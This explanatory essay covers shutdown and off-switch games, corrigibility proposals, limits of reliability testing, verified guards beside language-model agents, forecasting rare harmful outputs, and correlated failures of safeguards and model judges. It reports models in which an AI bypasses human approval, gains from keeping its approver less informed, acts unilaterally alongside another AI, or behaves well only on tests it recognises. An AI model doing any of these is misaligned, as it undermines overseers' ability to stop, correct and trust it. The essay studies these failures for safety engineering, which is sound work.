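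The faulty robot would still ignore the human if Carey had chosen less dramatic numbers than −50 and 10%. Smaller numbers would only reduce the average loss from the error, and people need the switch when the robot is faulty. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

### Resting shutdown on a small module

Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on one small module that detects shutdown orders and overrides everything else. The module should be simple enough for programmers to verify, and it should work even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. This design has better assumption coverage because the module is far more likely to be correct than the whole of the robot's reasoning.

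He requires that the module be able to override the robot's actions, that the robot have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and that the robot have some small incentive to keep it. All three must hold across a broad range of errors in the robot's reward function, prior beliefs and list of available actions.

Programmers could verify the override by examining the module. The two requirements about incentives are much harder to verify because they concern the rest of the robot, the part that may be faulty. Even a perfect module does nothing if the robot bypasses it or builds a second robot without one. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe a system that meets all three requirements, but he does not construct one, and his attempt at the right incentives failed because of a trivial gain.

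Other work tries to make robots accept shutdown without relying on their estimates of what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result requires a robot that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, which is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the robot separate utilities for deferring and for keeping the switch accessible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents with no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. Such agents would not need to be uncertain about their goals.

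These approaches would protect against Carey's sign error if it affected only the robot's ordinary task, but not if the programmer made the same error in the utility for deferring. Someone still has to specify a goal correctly, although a goal about switches is much smaller than a description of everything a person wants.

### When the robot knows something the human does not

The basic game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the others: the human is rational, asking the human does not lower the payoff, the game lasts one round, and both players want the same outcome.

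In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot's code is compatible with one version or the other, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code. Not running it gives a payoff of 0.

| Her system | Legacy code (made for 1.0) | Modern code (made for 2.0) |
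|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the robot always defers. On version 1.0, the human faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she faces −1 or +5, so she approves. The average over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The robot can do better by running legacy code without asking and deferring only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields +3 or −1. Modern code yields 0 or +5, because the human refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average payoff is 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal arrangement, so a robot should sometimes act without asking the human it serves, even if she is perfectly rational.

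If the robot told her which code it has, she could choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2, and the robot could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot can communicate everything it has observed, or if she already knows all of it, there is an optimal arrangement in which the robot always defers. They also prove that if the robot knows everything she knows, there is an optimal arrangement in which it never defers.

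Partial remedies, such as giving the human more information or letting the robot send more kinds of messages, can make the robot defer less. In a second example, the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the robot always defers if the human sees only the first digit. If she sees the full version number, the robot's optimal policy is to run one of the two types of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she can no longer veto that type of code. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which the robot goes from always deferring to almost never deferring when it can send one more kind of message.

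This happens partly because deferring itself gives the human information. In the file example, a human who knows the robot's policy can infer that the code is modern whenever the robot asks. But the problem remains if she ignores this clue and decides only on what she can see. The robot can still defer less when she is better informed, and giving her more information can now also lower the payoff. The robot could then have an incentive to keep her less informed, even though they share the same payoff.

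A company whose agent reads emails that the approver never opens is in a similar position. Showing her the original invoice along with the draft moves closer to full communication, but these results don't guarantee that showing her more information will always make bypassing her less attractive to the agent.

### More than one robot

A second robot can remove the first robot's reason to wait for human approval. Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If one system is switched off, the other gets 5 by waiting for approval and 4 by acting, so it would wait. If both systems are on, each country gets 6 when both wait and 3 when both act. When only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2.

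It is an equilibrium for both systems to wait, meaning that neither gains by changing its choice alone. It is also an equilibrium for both to act, because a system that waits while the other acts gets 2 instead of 3. With these payoffs, each system should wait only if it thinks there is at least a one-third chance that the other will wait. Each system can pass every test when tested alone and still act without permission when it meets the other.

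The two countries in this example have different payoffs, so the problem is partly ordinary rivalry. To remove that rivalry, Agrawal and colleagues also study robots that share one payoff. They find that if the value of both robots acting is the sum of the values of each acting alone, robots that defer individually also defer together. They call this result knife-edge because deference can fail once the actions interact.

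Dable-Heath and colleagues find that a robot can become more willing to accept supervision as the supervisor becomes less rational. This happens under some conditions in those of their games where two robots want what the human wants but are unsure whether each one's best move depends on what the other does.

They also model a robot that defends a computer network against an attacker and can ask a human for instructions. If the robot believes that she is rational and shares its goals, it asks whenever it has any relevant uncertainty about the payoffs. If she chooses at random, it gains nothing by asking, and if her goals oppose its own, it never asks. They assume that the attacker does not know the human exists, which favors the defender.

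### What survives, and the switch that does not work

An analyst can calculate the margin in favour of deferring, which human error and the cost of asking reduce. In the payment example the margin is 1.0, so the robot still has a reason to defer if errors are small. An organisation can work out how much of the margin remains by measuring how often its approvers refuse good payments or accept bad ones. A robot with a sign error in its reward function has no margin, whatever the average over all robots. Where there is private information or more than one robot, a better supervisor can get fewer questions instead of more. Measuring her error rate would not reveal this, so the analyst has to model who knows what in the deployment.

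In most of these models, the switch always works once the human presses it. Soares and colleagues, who posed the shutdown problem in 2015, wanted robots that also tend to repair broken safety measures such as shutdown buttons. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets that requirement aside, and Thornley's narrower version of the problem also omits it. Nayebi defines a switch as functional if waiting and receiving an "off" reply leads to shutdown. This definition makes the assumption explicit, but an operator cannot use it to estimate how often the switch fails.

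To add a failing switch to the payment example, suppose that the approver is perfect, that payments go ahead unless she stops them, and that the switch fails with probability f when she presses it. Deferring is then worth 5.4 − f, which is better than acting for any f below 1, so the robot's willingness to defer is no evidence that anyone can stop it. Even if the switch fails nine times in ten, the robot still defers, and 9% of all payments go to fraudsters.

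The company could instead hold every payment until an approval arrives. A connection fault that loses approvals with probability f then blocks some good payments but lets no bad ones through. Deferring is worth 5.4 × (1 − f), which falls below 4.4 when f exceeds 18.5%. This design is safer, but it gives the robot more reason to bypass the approval step, so the company also needs the bank to reject any payment without an approval.

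## How far testing can support a claim that a system will not fail

In the payment example, the stop switch failed with probability f, and the company could estimate f only by pressing the switch many times and counting the failures. Engineers call f a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when someone needs it. The claim that the switch never fails means that f is zero. Successful presses can establish an upper bound on f, but no number of them can establish that it is zero.

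### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose the switch fails with the same probability p each time, and that one press has no effect on the next. The chance of n presses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim of at most 1 failure in 100, and 3,000 support a claim of at most 1 in 1,000.

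If one trial fails, the same reasoning gives a bound of about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 4,700 trials to support a bound of 1 in 1,000. If engineers then repair the fault, the earlier trials were run on a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair.

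For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. To support a claimed rate of one failure per billion hours, the system would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing. A hundred copies running side by side would still need 3,400 years. One per billion hours is the figure most often quoted for catastrophic failures in airliners. This requirement is not excessive, since Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

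### Looking for a shorter route

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined several ways to reduce the testing required. One is to remove bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They used data from an experiment on six programs, one of which failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended each program's trend to a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Finding only the last bug that must be removed to reach that probability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

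Testing improves reliability more slowly as it goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

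Running several versions of a program and letting them vote doesn't avoid the problem either. Their small failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli show that confirming independence by experiment would take as long as testing the whole system.

An analyst could also start from a belief that the software is good. Littlewood and Strigini work out how much that belief contributes to the conclusion and how much the testing does. For an observer who starts with no view, the chance that a program survives another t hours after running for t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An analyst who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe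 before testing that the program has that chance.

A developer's good record justifies only a little of that belief. If a method has worked in all n past projects, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will work in the next one. After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a 1-in-12 chance of falling short.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run an input in a tenth of a second, testing to the aircraft standard takes about 16 months instead of a million years. They considered this exception irrelevant to flight controls, but an invoice agent comes much closer to fitting it. A company with 200 invoices a day could replay 3,000 old ones overnight. Someone would then have to check whether each draft payment was right, which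 would take 100 hours at two minutes each.

Faster computers have made this exception more important. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini observe that emulators now make very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt concerns the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct. They stand by their main conclusion but deny that it sets one numerical limit for all software. The reliability an analyst can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing she can pay for. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes how IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

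### A complex channel beside a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to support a stronger claim when one part of a system is very simple. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible that so much software was faultless. It was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system does much less and works without software, so an engineer might reasonably claim that its design contains no faults.

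Channel A is the complex system and channel B is the simple one. pA is the probability that A fails on a random demand. For B, Littlewood and Rushby instead define pB as the probability that B is *imperfect*, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. One can think of pB as the share of faulty designs among the designs that comparable teams might have produced for the same job.

The reactor stays in danger only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability that the whole system fails on a demand is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect, which they show equals pA × pB.

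An assessor can multiply these probabilities because imperfection is a property of the whole channel and doesn't vary from demand to demand. If he already knows pA, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability he should give to A failing on this demand. He couldn't multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels, because they often fail on the same hard demands.

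The independence holds only once pA and pB are known, but assessors have to estimate both, and their doubts about the two may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a careful or a careless company built the system. From a careful company, A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. From a careless one, A fails on 9 in 1,000 and B has a 19% chance. Multiplying the two figures for each company and then averaging the results gives the correct rate, 8.6 failures in 10,000 demands. Multiplying the average for A (5 in 1,000) by the average for B (10%) gives only 5 in 10,000, which is too low because it ignores that a careless company makes both A and B worse.

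Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by putting all the linked doubt into a third number, C, the assessor's probability that some fault affects both channels. They assume that the system fails every time if there is such a fault. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's estimates for the case without a shared fault. They consider 1 in 1,000 plausible for both PA and PB in a well-made system, and 1 in 100,000 for C. The result is about 1.1 failures in 100,000 demands, and C accounts for ten-elevenths of it. Improving both channels tenfold would barely change the total.

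They argue that only high-level faults, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs, could link the assessor's doubts, since a machine-checked proof is as credible for the hard cases as for the easy ones. It is less obvious that this covers a careless company. An assessor could raise C to allow for one, and in the example above a C of 4 in 10,000 would be enough. One reason not to make C very small is that expensive analyses supporting such claims about accidents are often wrong, as Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*.

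The estimate for B also rests on judgement. Littlewood and Rushby divide it among the ways a proof can mislead, such as a wrong specification or a gap between the proved program and the one that runs. But as Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011, nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Fonseca and colleagues did find bugs in verified software, although those programs were much larger than one that only shuts down a reactor. If B fails a test, the claim that it is perfect is false, however many tests it passed before.

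### When the simple channel acts and should not

A second channel, or monitor, that can shut down a reactor can also shut it down for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of these false alarms by multiplying the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect by the rate at which an imperfect monitor would raise them. Limiting false alarms can be harder than limiting missed failures, because a monitor can miss a failure only when the main channel fails but can raise a false alarm at any time. They suggest that a 1-in-1,000 chance of imperfection is enough to reduce missed failures greatly, but that limiting serious false alarms may require a chance of 1 in a million, unless testing shows that a faulty monitor would rarely raise one.

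Their example of a harmful false alarm involved no fault in the monitor. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as an impossible reading, and therefore as a sign that the electronics had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the instrument displays went blank for a while when the pilots needed them.

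The monitor did exactly what its designers had specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that nobody can credibly estimate the probability that the properties a monitor checks are perfect, because those properties are only a model of events in the world. The engineer instead has to ask how often the model is wrong, and that rate roughly adds to the monitor's own failure rate.

### A language model beside a verified guard

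The invoice company could arrange its payments in the same way. Channel A would be the agent, and channel B would be the guard, perhaps fifty lines of code proven to check each payment against the approved list of accounts. Only the guard could plausibly be free of faults, because its whole specification fits in a sentence. Nobody has a complete specification for reading an invoice correctly, and developers know that their language models sometimes misread invoices.

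Suppose the company tests the agent on 300 invoices and it never orders a payment to an unlisted account. The 3/n rule puts the agent's failure probability at no more than 1 in 100. If an assessor estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance that the guard is imperfect, and ignores shared faults for now, at most 1 payment in 100,000 goes to an unlisted account.

The arrangement makes a year without failures more likely than that figure suggests. If the company makes 10,000 payments a year, a perfect guard lets none of them go to an unlisted account, while a faulty one might let through 100. Since the guard has at least a 99.9% chance of being perfect, the company has at least that chance of a whole year without such a payment. An ordinary system that failed independently on 1 payment in 100,000 would have only about a 90% chance. This calculation leaves out faults shared by the agent and the guard, which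 have to be added back. For example, if the agent can edit the approved list, an error in the agent can get a payment past a perfect guard.

The guard cannot check whether the goods arrived, whether the amount is right, or which approved supplier sent the invoice. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) calls this kind of program a partial checker, because its specification leaves some errors undetected for the sake of simplicity. Even a flawless guard gives no protection against those errors, so any claim about them has to rest on tests of the agent. If the agent pays the wrong approved supplier once in 500 invoices, proving the guard correct doesn't change that rate.

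The same limit applies to guards on a model's output. A short program can check that an answer contains no account numbers, but nobody has a short specification for "this answer would not help a poisoner". A learned model used to judge this is a second channel A, so the argument from possible perfection doesn't apply to it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Where a simple guard is not enough, developers have to find out how often the model itself misbehaves. The 3/n rule records only whether each answer was acceptable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, gets more information from each query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a question a hundred times and still give a harmful answer on the next attempt. The researchers estimate the probability of a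 harmful answer to each query, even when it is tiny, and study how the largest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

One forecasting method extrapolates from the ten queries in the test set that are most likely to get a harmful answer. It assumes a trend taken from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. If p is the probability that the worst query gets a harmful answer, each tenfold increase in the number of queries should multiply −ln p by the same fraction. Suppose that −ln p is 16 for the worst of 100 queries and 12 for the worst of 1,000, so the fraction is three quarters. It should then be 9 for the worst of 10,000 and 6.75 for the worst of 100,000. This means that p rises from about 1 in 9 million for the worst of 100 queries to about 1 in 850 for the worst of 100,000, although nobody has seen a harmful answer yet.

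Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they predicted from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

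The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The method also did well in a smaller, more realistic experiment that counted any answer containing a key ingredient. It correctly predicted three times out of four whether at least one query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

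In another test, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for a model acting as an assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it was 0.14 for questions where no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

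A model used at scale can also be dangerous even if no single query is especially likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing one, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk as well, for up to 500,000 queries.

The researchers expect their forecasting method to extend to billions of queries, since the line on the graph would have to continue only a little further. Butler and Finelli would probably not have accepted this, because they saw little reason to believe that a model accurate at moderate reliability stays accurate at very high reliability, where nobody can check it. The forecasts are good enough to warn a developer that a behaviour is likely to appear, but a low forecast for a billion queries is weaker evidence that it will not, because the researchers tested the trend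 over a factor of less than a thousand.

### When a measured rate stops applying

Both the 3/n rule and the forecasts require the test cases to be a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others, and that engineers have no method for converting a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. If the invoice company tests its agent on domestic suppliers and then expands abroad, the 3,000 clean trials no longer support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, though the agent may still be that reliable. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, and they acknowledge that people may adapt their queries to the model. An attacker who does this chooses queries deliberately, so a random sample of ordinary queries does not represent them.

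A new version of the model restarts the count, even if the company changes nothing else. Test results for its other safeguards may no longer hold either. Popov and Strigini explain that a checker's inputs include the main program's outputs, so a different program presents the same checker with different errors. An automatic checker that caught 95% of the old agent's mistakes might catch fewer of the new one's. If a guard is perfect, it stays perfect, because it handles every possible order correctly. After an update, the company therefore has to estimate PA again but can keep its estimate of PB.

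If a model can recognise a test, its test results are not reliable evidence of how it will behave in use, even when the invoices look realistic. Suppose the agent never fails on an invoice it recognises as a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Of 3,000 clean trials, only the 300 it didn't recognise are evidence about real invoices, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the trials provide no evidence about real invoices, and running more doesn't help. The tester usually doesn't know what share of the tests the agent recognises, so she can't correct for it.

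She can make the test harder to recognise by using live invoices. The company could let the agent draft payments while its staff go on paying the invoices by hand, then compare the drafts with what the staff paid. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest applying their forecasts to a model already in use, where the highest probability observed so far would show how close the model is to an unwanted behaviour. Testing a model in use removes much of the difference between test and deployment, but the model is already serving users while the evidence is being collected.

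## Safeguards that fail together

If testing cannot show that a safeguard never fails, the usual next step is to accept that each safeguard sometimes fails, add more of them, and multiply their failure probabilities. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the result depends on whether the failures are independent. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that they always fail at the same time, the figure is 10%. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time would then fail a tenth as often as all ten combined.

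Real safeguards lie between these extremes, which are nine orders of magnitude apart. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe their safety work as layers of this kind, so where their layers fall in that range matters a great deal.

### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out why programs can fail together even if their authors never meet. They imagine a large population of programmers who could write a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of them whose program would get that input wrong, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. Pick two of the programs at random. On any one input, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arrive in use gives

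P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

An analyst who multiplies the two failure probabilities gets only the first term. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so two programs chosen this way fail independently only in that case. Programs can fail together even if their programmers didn't copy each other or share a misconception.

Suppose the invoice company has two automatic checkers. On 99% of bad invoices, each checker has a 0.001 chance of missing the problem. The other 1% are awkward, and each checker misses those half the time. A checker's overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6%. If their misses were independent, we could square that rate and expect both to miss about 1 bad invoice in 28,000. The true figure is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or 1 in 400, about 70 times higher. Nearly all the invoices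 that both checkers miss are awkward ones.

Each additional checker only halves the number of awkward invoices that get through, but an analyst who multiplies the checkers' miss rates believes that it divides the total number of misses by 167.

Voting can do even worse. If three programs with these error rates vote on each answer, the majority is wrong 0.50% of the time, compared with 0.60% for one program and 0.01% for three programs that fail independently. Adding more voters never brings the rate below 0.5%, because the majority is wrong on half of the awkward inputs however many programs vote. If each awkward input caused 60% of programs to fail instead of 50%, a vote among three would be wrong on 65% of those inputs, and each extra pair of voters would raise that rate.

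Eckhardt and Lee proved their formula, but they had hardly any data on how much difficulty varies in practice.

### Adding a shared cause to the calculation

Nuclear engineers often use a cruder method, the *beta factor*. They divide a component's failures into those with a cause of its own and those with a cause that disables all the similar components at once, such as a flood in the room where all the pumps stand. β is the share of failures of the second kind. If each of n components fails on demand with probability Q, then

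P(all fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the first doesn't shrink. Dung and Mai's safeguards have a Q of 10%. If β is also 10%, two safeguards fail together 1.8% of the time, three 1.07%, and ten 1%. The last seven add almost nothing, and all ten together are only as good as a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time. The term βQ plays the same role as the shared-fault term C in Littlewood and Rushby's argument about a complex channel beside a simple one.

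The method assumes that a shared cause defeats every component, which can be too pessimistic. In the invoice example, the second checker misses about 42% of what the first one misses, so β for the pair is about 0.42. A third checker would still catch half of the invoices that got past both, but the beta formula does not account for this. Engineers can estimate β from records of past failures if they have enough. A new kind of safeguard has no such records, so somebody has to choose a number.

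For identical copies of a program that receive the same input, β is close to 1 for any fault in the program. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) collects examples. The Ariane 5 rocket had two navigation units with the same hardware and software. A number overflowed in both, and each shut itself down as designed, the backup just before the active unit. The rocket was lost. In 2020, all three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and the pilots braked manually, stopping about 30 feet from the end of the runway. The software had been through more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other report of this kind of failure.

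Safety standards address this problem but don't give a number for software. Ashmore and colleagues report that IEC 61508 requires an analysis of common causes of failure, and that DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, states that how much two programs differ usually can't be measured.

### Programs written separately

In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson measured how often separately written programs fail together. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, a different 200 for each program, so that a common set would not filter out common faults.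 Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Of the 27 programs students wrote for Knight and Leveson's experiment, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee's model would lead one to expect this similarity.

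In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems running a total of 23 models, and had each model write a program from the original specification in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, a much larger share than among the students' programs.

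The other programs did not fail independently. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates how closely their failures were linked, because about 85 of the expected 115 come from chance overlaps with one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures in the experiment. Among the 17 Rust programs, Ron and colleagues expected about 5 coincidences and found 419. There were 210 possible pairs of programs that failed at least once. In 121 of them, both programs failed on exactly the same tests, and many of those pairs had different agents or programming languages.

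Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The programs therefore wrongly classified the points as not fitting. According to Ron and colleagues, later research on the students' programs also traced most of the coincident failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometry.

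Ron and colleagues put much of the blame on hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but difficulty and ambiguity are different problems. The requirement about circles is clear but hard to implement, and the programs got it wrong. Two other conditions, which concern angles, are ambiguous. The specification doesn't define how to compare an angle with a threshold when the comparison allows a small tolerance, and some programs used a different method from the reference program. A "failure" on these conditions only means a disagreement with the researchers' own reading. Rewriting the specification would settle that disagreement, but it wouldn't by itself stop an agent from using the wrong circle.

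### How much voting helped

Programs whose failures are correlated can still be worth combining. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let the majority decide each answer. In the million tests, single programs averaged 387 failures and groups of three averaged 131. No failures occurred in 11,844 of the groups (68%), compared with 56% of the single programs. They conclude that having agents write several versions is a useful engineering strategy.

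The number of flawless groups is less impressive than it looks, because most of them were certain to succeed. Of these groups, 10,296 contained at least two of the 27 flawless programs and so could never lose a vote. Only the other 1,548 were flawless because their faulty programs failed on different inputs. They make up 22% of the 7,000 groups in which at least two members had faults.

The fall in the average also depends heavily on the one very poor program, which two better programs can usually outvote. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures each, and a company that ran the same tests could have discarded the poor one. At the 95th percentile, voting made almost no difference, with 429 failures for single programs and 419 for groups.

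Voting cut failures threefold, but would have cut them more than a thousandfold if the programs had failed independently. The 115 coincidences expected under independence, spread over 1,128 possible pairs of programs, come to about one for every ten pairs. A group of three contains three pairs, so it would have failed about 0.3 times in a million tests. The measurements come from a single specification and one program per combination of agent, model and language.

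*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study with smaller tasks. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five languages to 224 problems from programming contests. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. Of the rest, a single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, a vote among three 90%, and a vote among five 91%. Votes among three and five achieved 43% and 44% of the gain calculated for programs that fail independently, but only 27% and 24% when all the programs came from the same model.

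Using different models helped more than using different programming languages, and changing the prompt made hardly any difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. But no combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached 97%, while GPT-OSS, one of the two models in that pair, reached 98% alone. None of the twelve models was among the largest frontier models. For a company in this position, buying the best model would have been cheaper than running several together and would have worked slightly better.

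The independence baseline in this study treats all tests of a given type as equally difficult. Some of the measured correlation may therefore come from tests that are hard for every model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, rather than from tendencies the models share. The vote fails in either case, but a designer who wants to fix it needs to know the cause, because adding a model with different tendencies may not help with a test that is hard for every model. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs to look for causes and found that programs which failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. Low overlap in test failures can therefore make two programs look more different than they are.

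### Models that make the same mistakes

The same question arises when a company uses one language model to check another. If the two tend to give the same wrong answer, the checker will approve the error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, with 71 models, and 42% of the time on another, with 349 models. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%, respectively. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

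In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure, which adjusts for how often two models would agree by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually match on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, they score 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to every option. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes.

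They also tested nine models as judges, which marked other models' written answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the models being marked. In one case, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model above a stronger Llama model. It marked 71% of the small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of the Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

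Better models may not always make more similar mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that on code, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies used different tasks and measures, however. Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same test, while Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers. Errors in an answer key could also explain some of the multiple-choice result, since two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues found less overlap between models from different companies than between models from the same one, and Nogueira and colleagues found less between different models than within a single model, but some overlap remained in both studies.

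*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) suggests a way for an organisation to measure the overlap in its own system. It extends Eckhardt and Lee's formula to a pair of parts, one that produces work and one that checks it. The chance that an error gets past both is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between those rates across cases. The covariance is positive if the cases hard for one part are also hard for the other. It can be negative if the two work so differently that each is strong where the other is weak, and the pair then lets fewer errors through than if the parts failed independently.

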